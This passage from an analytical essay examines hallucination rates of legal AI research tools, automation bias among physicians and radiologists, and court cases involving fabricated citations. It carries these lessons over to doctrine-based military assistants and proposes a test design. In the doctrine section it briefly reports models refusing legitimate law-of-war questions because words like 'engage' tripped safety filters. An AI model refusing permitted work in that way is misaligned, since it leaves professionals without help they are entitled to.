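vLex's *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release, announced that Vincent hallucinated even less than humans. A difference of one, three against four, cannot support that. If every student finished, each condition produced 254 assignments, so the counts work out to about 1.2 hallucinations per 100 assignments with Vincent, 1.6 without AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. Even the gap between the two tools is less secure than it looks. If they were equally likely to cause hallucinations, and each hallucination were independent, a split at least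 as lopsided as 11 to 3 would occur about 6% of the time. The abstract of the journal version is more careful than the press release, and credits Vincent only with avoiding additional hallucinations.

These errors are in finished work, so they reflect both the tool and the student. The trial measured h × (1 − d) and cannot separate h from d. Vincent may have made few errors, or it may have made many that the students removed. The students had also received training on the tools and presumably knew that someone would examine their work, which probably made them more careful than a lawyer facing a deadline.

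Overall accuracy did not improve much with Vincent on any assignment, and it fell on one. The gains were mainly in clarity, organization and professionalism. These benefit clients, but polished writing could also make a supervisor less likely to suspect a mistake.

### Physicians given wrong advice

Medical researchers have tested checking more directly, by planting errors and seeing whether doctors accept them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, released in 2025, reports a randomized trial of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. According to NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. One group saw error-free suggestions, and the other saw suggestions containing deliberate,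 clinically significant errors. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT. The physicians exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, despite their training.

Because the comparison group received correct advice, the gap combines the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The trial didn't measure how either group would have done without advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that included this baseline. Wrong AI recommendations lowered diagnostic accuracy significantly below it. The review reports that correct ones made an accurate decision ten times as likely, but that figure presumably refers to odds, because a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold.

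An older experiment on mammograms gives a clearer idea of how large the effect could be. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes how Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

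| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If lawyers caught wrong answers as often as the very experienced radiologists did, they would miss about 19 of the 34 bad answers in the example above. They would miss 27 at the inexperienced radiologists' rate.

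Those numbers are not a reliable forecast for legal or medical chatbots, because the radiologists were judging images and had no cited source to open. A lawyer who reads the cited case has a better chance of noticing a problem, but lawyers can skip that reading, while the radiologists always had the evidence in front of them. However, the share of wrong suggestions (30%) was close to the error rate of Westlaw's tool in the Stanford test.

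The review of medical education also reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify. If this holds for retrieval tools, users will most trust miscitations and misread sources, because these errors take the longest to check. Explaining a recommendation to users does not consistently reduce automation bias, and it occasionally increases their trust in wrong advice. A link to a real but irrelevant source could plausibly have the same effect.

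People don't always defer to a model's answers. The randomized trial *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* found that students using a language model diagnosed more accurately than either unaided students or the model alone. Copying the model would only have matched its accuracy, so the students must have rejected or corrected some of its mistakes.

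### What the court record can show

Court decisions record some of the errors that lawyers failed to catch. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions involving material fabricated by AI. Clio reported a total of over 1,700 for July, and Hicks put the total at more than 2,000 worldwide in November 2026. Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

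In an earlier analysis of 114 American cases from the database, Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society found that 90% of the law firms involved were solo practices or small firms. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defense lawyers in 31%. Large firms may check more carefully, but the analysis cannot establish this without data on how many filings each kind of firm makes with AI.

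Because the same denominator is missing, no one can calculate an error rate from the database. A rising count could reflect more use of AI, worse checking by lawyers or more vigilant judges.

The numerator is also incomplete. *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (The Volokh Conspiracy, March 2025) pointed out that most American cases are in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely reach Westlaw. *AI Hallucination Stemming from Contract Lawyer's Research* (2025), on the same legal blog, added that many hallucinations never appear in a court decision.

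Even invented cases, the easiest errors to find, can get past several professionals. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026) describes *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, a dispute between former spouses over a dog. One side's lawyer cited cases that did not exist. The other side's lawyer did not notice and cited them in a proposed order, and the trial court's order cited them too. The appeals court held that the side whose lawyer had drafted the proposed order had forfeited its right to challenge the decision.

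A judge or opposing lawyer who looks up a cited case and finds that it doesn't exist has clear proof of an error. A slightly overstated holding is harder to prove and may pass for ordinary advocacy, so the database probably undercounts the errors most typical of retrieval tools. Of the 11 opinions in the March 2025 count, ten concerned invented citations and only one concerned invented quotations from real cases.

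The database also cannot show how retrieval tools perform. The software was unidentified in most of the 114 cases in the Stanford CIS analysis, and half of the remaining cases involved a version of ChatGPT. *Farris* is unusual because the court could tie the draft to a professional legal product.

### The duty to check

American courts have consistently held the lawyer responsible, whatever the software did. Chief Judge Elrod (2026) set out the position of the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, a case about credit reporting. The judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misrepresentations of law or fact in a reply brief filed by a lawyer named Heather Hersh.

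The brief cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as reversing a sanctions award, but the decision had affirmed one. Westlaw's tool made the same kind of mistake in the Stanford test. Elrod observed that AI errors in court are now often false quotations or statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognize than fake cases.

Hersh first told the court that she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases. When the judges asked where she had found them, she named six legal databases and products. The judges checked the case summaries on CourtListener, Justia and FindLaw and found none of the false quotations. Two of the others, Casetext and vLex, are generative AI products, but the court did not establish that either had produced the errors. It concluded that Hersh had used AI to draft much or all of the brief and had done nothing to verify it. It ordered her to pay $2,500,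 partly because her answers had been evasive.

The Fifth Circuit had earlier considered requiring lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. It decided against the rule because lawyers already had to make sure their filings were accurate. Under *Fletcher*, lawyers may use AI but must ensure that both the authorities and the legal propositions it generates are trustworthy, so confirming only that each case exists is not enough.

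According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Florida's supreme court amended its rules in May 2026 to require filings to include verification that the legal authorities in them exist and are accurately cited. Such a rule may remind lawyers to check, but it doesn't reduce the time they need to read the authorities.

### A mistaken belief about the software

Lawyers may also skip a check because they think the software has already done it. LAist's *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit* (August 2026) reported on filings in a former homeowner's suit against the insurer. In *Lacey*, a separate case, the faulty brief came from lawyers suing State Farm.

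According to Brinsa's blog post *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, the homeowner's lawyers told the court that they could not find cases State Farm had cited. One of the insurer's lawyers then reviewed the filings and reported that seven citations across eight documents were to nonexistent cases. She had used Irys, a platform built for legal work. She said she had mistakenly believed that it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it checked citations internally.

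According to Brinsa, current Irys documentation describes a case search that runs on CourtListener and a separate function for checking citations. A user could easily assume that a product that searches for cases also verifies them, though the documentation doesn't establish which features the lawyer had or used.

The effort of checking cannot explain this failure, because seven quick searches would have exposed all seven cases. In the formula, the lawyer's belief brought d close to zero for errors that are normally the easiest to catch. A Los Angeles judge ordered a State Farm attorney to pay $999.99. Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations* notes that this was one cent below the amount that would have required a notice to the State Bar.

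### Whether a flawed tool can still beat unaided work

Lawyers and doctors make mistakes without AI, so a tool does not have to be perfect to be worth using. If unaided work has an error rate of u, measured in the same way and with equally serious errors, then a tool reduces errors whenever

h × (1 − d) < u

If a tool hallucinates in 17% of answers and a lawyer catches 80% of those errors, 3.4% of answers will still contain one. A lawyer who would make errors in 5% of answers without the tool is therefore better off using it, but one who would make errors in only 2% is worse off unless the time saved makes up for the extra errors.

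Clio makes this argument for Vincent, relying on the Schwarcz trial, which partly supports it. LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that Vincent raised the quality of work by 8% to 15% on the assignments where it helped, and cut completion time by 14% to 37% on five of the six assignments. Hallucinations were about as common with Vincent as without AI. Using Vincent was a sensible choice for a student with similar assignments. Neither vLex nor OpenAI funded the trial, although both gave participants free access.

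Clio overstates the results when it writes that AI can turn hours of work into minutes without adding errors. At the measured savings, an hour's work would take 38 to 52 minutes. The work done with Vincent was also less accurate on one assignment, even though the number of hallucinations didn't rise.

In medicine, the benefit of AI depends on whether doctors can tell good advice from bad. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with a language model and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access evidently did not use much of its good advice, so encouraging users to be suspicious of everything can also lead them to reject good advice.

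The people who gain most from these tools may also be the least able to catch their mistakes. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses significantly improved the performance of less-experienced physicians but not that of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the gain. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists overcame a wrong suggestion less than half as often as very experienced ones. A hospital or law firm could therefore get better work on average from its junior staff and still need someone senior to read the sources.

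## What the findings suggest for assistants built on military doctrine

Military staffs also look up rules in large official libraries, and some now use AI to do it. Doctrine is the published guidance on how a force organizes, plans and fights. In the United States, joint doctrine covers operations that involve more than one service, and each service also publishes its own manuals. A doctrine-grounded assistant searches only approved publications and holdings. It works much like a legal research tool, so it will probably make the same kinds of error, though not necessarily at the same rate.

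### The tools in use

The largest American deployment is GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal platform for commercial chatbots, which had more than 2 million users in one week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*). The platform offered Google's Gemini before the Pentagon added ChatGPT and Grok for about 3 million military and civilian staff (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access*). Staff can use the ChatGPT version with controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret (Oliverio, 2026, *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*). These are general-purpose chatbots, and most questions people ask them probably have nothing to do with doctrine.

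CamoGPT, which the Army's AI Integration Center began prototyping in 2024, is closer to a doctrine-grounded assistant. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that thousands of people use it daily and that it draws on Army data such as internal doctrine and training materials. Its listing on Tradewind AI, a defense marketplace, describes a prototype that searches documents or whole collections that users upload and can share with colleagues.

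That design makes users responsible for the documents the assistant searches. LexisNexis decides which cases Lexis+ AI can search, but an officer who uploads an old manual to a shared CamoGPT workspace may give everyone in it outdated rules.

The Army's doctrine writers started with CamoGPT and now use commercial tools on the Pentagon's platform, according to Task & Purpose. *Army doctrine writers embrace AI to speed knowledge to the force* (Stenson, 2026) describes an AI-generated doctrine test question that relied on an outdated manual. The writers caught the error only because the person making the test was an expert on the topic, so a new lieutenant using the same tool might have missed it.

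### What researchers have measured

A limited web search in December 2026 found no published rate at which a doctrine assistant miscites its sources. The search did not cover military journals separately, so such a rate may exist. Researchers have mostly tested what models know about doctrine, using multiple-choice questions.

GPT-5 scored highest on the broadest of these tests. In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) wrote questions from public US doctrine and official defense news, and about two thirds of the multiple-choice questions concern doctrine. GPT-5 answered 92.2% of the 973 multiple-choice questions correctly, and a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on defense material answered 86.0% correctly. On 2,638 open-ended questions, an AI judge gave GPT-5 an average of 72.9 out of 100 for correctness, which, like the Vals scores, is not the share of answers that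 were correct.

GPT-5 also helped select the questions. It discarded those whose answer key it judged invalid, which probably removed some that it would have been marked wrong on. Five practitioners from a defense company then audited 400 questions and passed all of them, but a question could pass while failing one criterion, which could be factual correctness.

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 519 questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement (which govern when troops may use force) and military ethics. Average accuracy ranged from 81.1% to 95.4%, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three options. The models had no documents to consult. Each question is based on a single publication, which keeps the answer key clear but leaves out conflicts between publications.

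Some models refused questions in this test, apparently because words such as "engage" or "hostile intent" triggered their safety filters. A bigger library would not fix these refusals, though it would fix most of those by Ask Practical Law AI.

The closest work to a retrieval test comes from the Air Force and MIT Lincoln Laboratory. In *Large language models for closed-library multi-document query, test generation, and evaluation*, Randolph, Michaleas and Ricke (2025) had small, older models write test questions from Air Force publications, each with an answer and a paragraph reference. The chief instructor pilot of a fighter squadron reviewed 477 of the questions and found no fault with 354 (74%). The faults in the other 26% include misleading answers and invented meanings for acronyms, but also repetition and unnecessary explanation, so 26% is not a hallucination rate.

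Randolph and colleagues also found a trade-off in how software splits documents. When the models received a whole document of more than 10,000 characters, their questions covered less than 20% of it on average. Giving the models one sentence at a time solved this, but the researchers suspect that the missing context caused at least four of the seven kinds of fault.

In *A Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Powered Chatbot for Air Force Policy and Logistics Compliance*, a student project, Mahawar, Bhalla and colleagues (2025) compare their retrieval chatbot with NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot from the Air Force Research Laboratory. They report that their tool was 88% as accurate as NIPRGPT on 10 questions about one publication and 256% as accurate on 12 questions about another. They give no absolute figures, but because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, NIPRGPT cannot have scored above 39% on the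 second set.

They also measured how well the search worked within a single manual, using the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = average of (1 / position of the first relevant passage)

A search that always puts a relevant passage first scores 1. The best setup tested scored 0.528 on 17 questions, so a relevant passage came first for at most eight of them. The samples are tiny and most of the researchers were in high school, so this is weak evidence about military tools in general. It is still a useful warning that searching one official manual can be difficult.

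The Army has also built its own models and tests. *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Open-Source Large Language Models for the Army Domain* (2024) introduced TRACLM, a series of models trained on unclassified Army doctrine, and MilBench, a set of tests that includes questions from West Point. The US Army War College later used the name MilBench for a different project, in which faculty gave four commercial models the college's oral examination and failed none of them. That is a strong result for strategic reasoning, but it is little evidence of whether a model would cite the current edition of a manual.

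### Legal errors translated into doctrine

Each kind of error found in legal tools has a plausible military equivalent.

| Error | Example in doctrine | How a user could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A paragraph that the manual does not contain | Look up the paragraph number |
| Miscitation | A real publication cited for a rule it lacks | Read the cited passage |
| Outdated authority | A rule from a superseded edition | Check the edition against the official library |
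| Wrong precedence | A service manual placed above a joint publication | Compare the two and know which prevails |
| Wrong scope | Guidance for one theater applied in another | Check which forces and area it covers |
| Overstated advice | "May" read as "must" | Compare the verbs |

If a joint publication conflicts with a service publication, the joint one prevails unless the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs has issued more current and specific guidance or the Secretary of War has directed otherwise. This rule is in the standard preface for joint publications, which appears in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process* (2025).

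An assistant could easily miss this rule because it is in the preface, so a passage retrieved from a later chapter will not include it. The service manual may also cover the topic in more detail and so rank higher in the search. Even if a model has the rule, it can't apply the exceptions unless the collection contains the Chairman's or the Secretary's guidance. US commanders in a multinational command should also follow the multinational doctrine that the United States has ratified, unless it conflicts with the joint publication. The right source can therefore depend on whose command the user serves under, and the assistant would need that information from the user.

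An assistant built on doctrine could also present text that isn't doctrine as if it were, much as a legal tool can present a party's argument as the court's ruling. Joint publications contain historical examples in blue boxes, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that readers should not treat these as doctrine. Software that converts a page to plain text may lose the box. Joint doctrine notes look official too, but they only describe emerging practice and have no authority.

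The difference between "may" and "must" matters because doctrine writers choose these verbs deliberately. The sample instructions for revising a joint publication tell writers to minimize "must, shall, and will", and the standard preface describes the contents as official advice, with the commander's judgment "paramount in all situations". An older, firmer instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff called joint doctrine authoritative guidance that "will be followed" unless the commander judges that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. A model trained on the older wording could make current advice sound more binding than it is.

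Acronyms are a further risk. Under the Joint Chiefs' rules, an abbreviation may have only one meaning within a publication, but it can have a different one elsewhere. If a passage uses the abbreviation without defining it, the model has to infer which meaning applies.

### One rule in two editions

Much can depend on the edition of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, which was first published in 2015. Lawfare quotes section 5.4.3.2 of the 2016 edition as stating that, under customary international law, "no legal presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects". The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), the first in a series of posts on the change, recounts that leading experts had called this position a "clear error".

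On July 11, 2023, the department's general counsel issued a revision that reversed the position. Under the new text of the same section, as quoted in a later Lieber Institute post, commanders and other decision-makers "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The post also quotes the old edition's concern that a presumption might encourage defenders to stop separating military targets from civilians.

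Suppose a collection contains both editions, and in December 2023 a staff officer asks, "Does the manual recognize a presumption of civilian status?" The correct answer is yes, with the condition about available information.

A keyword search could rank the outdated passage first because it contains the question's exact phrase, "presumption of civilian status", while the key sentence in the new edition contains neither "presumption" nor "civilian". A search using embeddings would probably match "presume" in the new sentence to "presumption", but such searches often place a rule close to its opposite because both concern the same subject. If the software passes only the old passage to the model, the answer will be wrong even though it accurately reflects its source.

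Readers can't detect the mistake from the section number, because 5.4.3.2 exists in both editions. A reference to section 5.5.3 also leads to different subjects depending on the edition. The original 2015 edition had the old rule in section 5.5.3.2, as another Lieber Institute post notes, while the 2023 revision added a new section 5.5.3 on verifying targets.

A model that receives both passages could still combine them badly. It might answer that no legal presumption exists but that commanders should presume protection as good practice, which turns a requirement into a suggestion while sounding balanced. The model could also attach the old edition's reasons to the new rule.

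A model that retrieves only the new passage can still make an error. If its training included eight years of discussion of the old rule, it might repeat that rule and link to the 2023 edition, much as Ask Practical Law AI did with the undue burden standard. Or it might report the new rule without the condition, which would suggest that commanders may never attack a person whose status was initially unclear.

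Deleting the 2016 edition would prevent only some of these failures, because lesson plans written before July 2023 may still contain the old rule and CamoGPT draws on training materials as well as doctrine. An investigator reviewing a 2021 strike might also need the 2016 edition, which was in force at the time. It would be safer to keep both editions, label every passage with the dates when it applied, and search the current edition unless the user specifies an earlier date. The answer should show the edition as well as the section number. The Department of Defense said in 2023 that it would continue to update the manual, so the problem could recur.

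### Whether doctrine is easier than law

There are good reasons to expect fewer errors from assistants built on military doctrine. Park and colleagues collected 8,119 public US defense publications, a far smaller collection than American case law. Official editors maintain these publications, and the last appendix of a revised joint publication lists the ones it supersedes. Software could use that list to retire old editions. American courts have no equivalent list, so lawyers need citators.

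A closed collection also makes some errors easier to detect. Masimov and colleagues explain that software can check whether an answer contradicts the collection, but checking a claim about anything outside it requires broader evidence or an expert.

But a small, tidy collection does not guarantee a low error rate. Each system tested by Das and colleagues searched a single legal text, and the results still varied with the model, the search method and the text. On general research questions about the GDPR, the Llama model did worst with embedding search, making errors in 46.6% of answers, but on those about the civil code it did worst with keyword search, at 39.4%. Military libraries can also be large. The Air Force alone has more than 11,400 regulatory publications, according to Mahawar and colleagues.

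The military case is also harder because doctrine leaves room for judgment, so an assistant can quote a publication correctly and still give poor advice for the situation. During an operation, a staff officer also has less time to check the cited sources than a lawyer preparing a brief, and is likely to miss more of the assistant's errors.

Orders can change faster than doctrine. Even an urgent change to a joint publication can take about six weeks if each step in the Joint Chiefs' process uses its full time limit, while a commander can issue a new order in a day. An assistant that searches only doctrine will miss the new order, but one that also searches orders loses much of the advantage of a stable, carefully edited collection.

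Outside testing is also harder. A chart from the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2025) shows that web access to current joint publications requires a military access card, and that some are available only on a secret network. Researchers without a clearance could not test an assistant on classified holdings.

A centrally managed library should reduce the use of outdated rules but will probably do much less to prevent misreadings. If users upload their own documents, even the first advantage may disappear.

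The Stanford rates of 17% and 33% depend on the products, the questions and the grading rules, all of which would be different in a military test. They are therefore not a sound estimate for military assistants, whose rates could be higher or lower.

### Designing a valid test

Doctrine experts should write the questions and preregister them, as Magesh and colleagues did. *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of military planning, is a good example of part of this approach. Its experts wrote the scoring criteria and checked the fictional crises, each of which comes with ten to twelve documents. None of that text is on the public internet, so models can't have memorized it.

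The questions also need to cover the situations in which doctrine assistants are most likely to fail.

| Type of question | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| False premise | Where does the 2023 Law of War Manual deny a presumption of civilian status? | Correct the premise |
| Superseded edition | What was the rule in June 2023, and what was it in December 2023? | Give both rules and cite the right edition for each |
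| Precedence | Which rule applies when a service manual and a joint publication conflict? | Give the joint rule and mention the exceptions |
| Strength of advice | Must a commander take a step that the text only recommends? | Explain that it is a recommendation |
| Unanswerable | What are a unit's rules of engagement today, if its orders are not in the collection? | Decline and suggest where to ask |

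Graders should check whether the cited paragraph supports each claim, whether the edition was in force, whether it applies to the user's command, and whether the answer preserves the strength of the advice. They should report rates per claim and per answer, and count unnecessary refusals separately.

If software does the grading, experts need to check its work without seeing its verdicts. Masimov and colleagues included a blind expert review of 100 claims for this purpose. Rechecking the claims the software accepted is especially important, because nobody would otherwise look at them again.

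The test must also be large enough to detect a change. To compare two versions of an assistant with error rates of p₁ and p₂, the number of questions needed for each version is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If an update raised the error rate from 5% to 10%, testers would need about 430 questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. This assumes the two sets of answers are independent.

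Testers should repeat the test whenever the model changes or the document collection changes substantially. A result for Gemini on GenAI.mil would not apply to ChatGPT or Grok, even if all three searched the same documents. Testers should also keep some questions secret so that developers cannot tune the assistant to them. For classified holdings, a cleared team outside the program could run the test and publish the error rates without the questions.

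### Reference questions and targeting advice

Such a test would measure how well an assistant handles reference work, such as finding a definition, the format of an order or the paragraph that assigns a duty. The answer is in the text, which the user can open. A mistake will often result in a wrong slide or a draft that someone has to correct.

Advice on targeting requires applying rules to incomplete information about a particular person or building. DVIDS, a military media service, published an account of an Army trial that compared CamoGPT's targeting plans with those of human planners. CamoGPT produced frameworks quickly but lacked depth in coordinating maneuver, planning deception and judging context, which the human planners had to supply. The account recommends that staff use the output as a starting point. That seems sensible, though the comparison does not provide an error rate.

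The Law of War Manual shows why the two uses need separate tests. If the assistant gives the old rule to an officer preparing a class, a colleague may catch the error before the class begins. If it gives the same answer to a targeting team that is unsure who is in a building, the error could contribute to an attack on civilians. The assistant could also quote the 2023 rule correctly and then misjudge whether the available information indicates a military objective. A citation check would not detect that error, so testers would need to use realistic cases with incomplete and conflicting reports, and have experienced targeting staff and military lawyers grade the answers.
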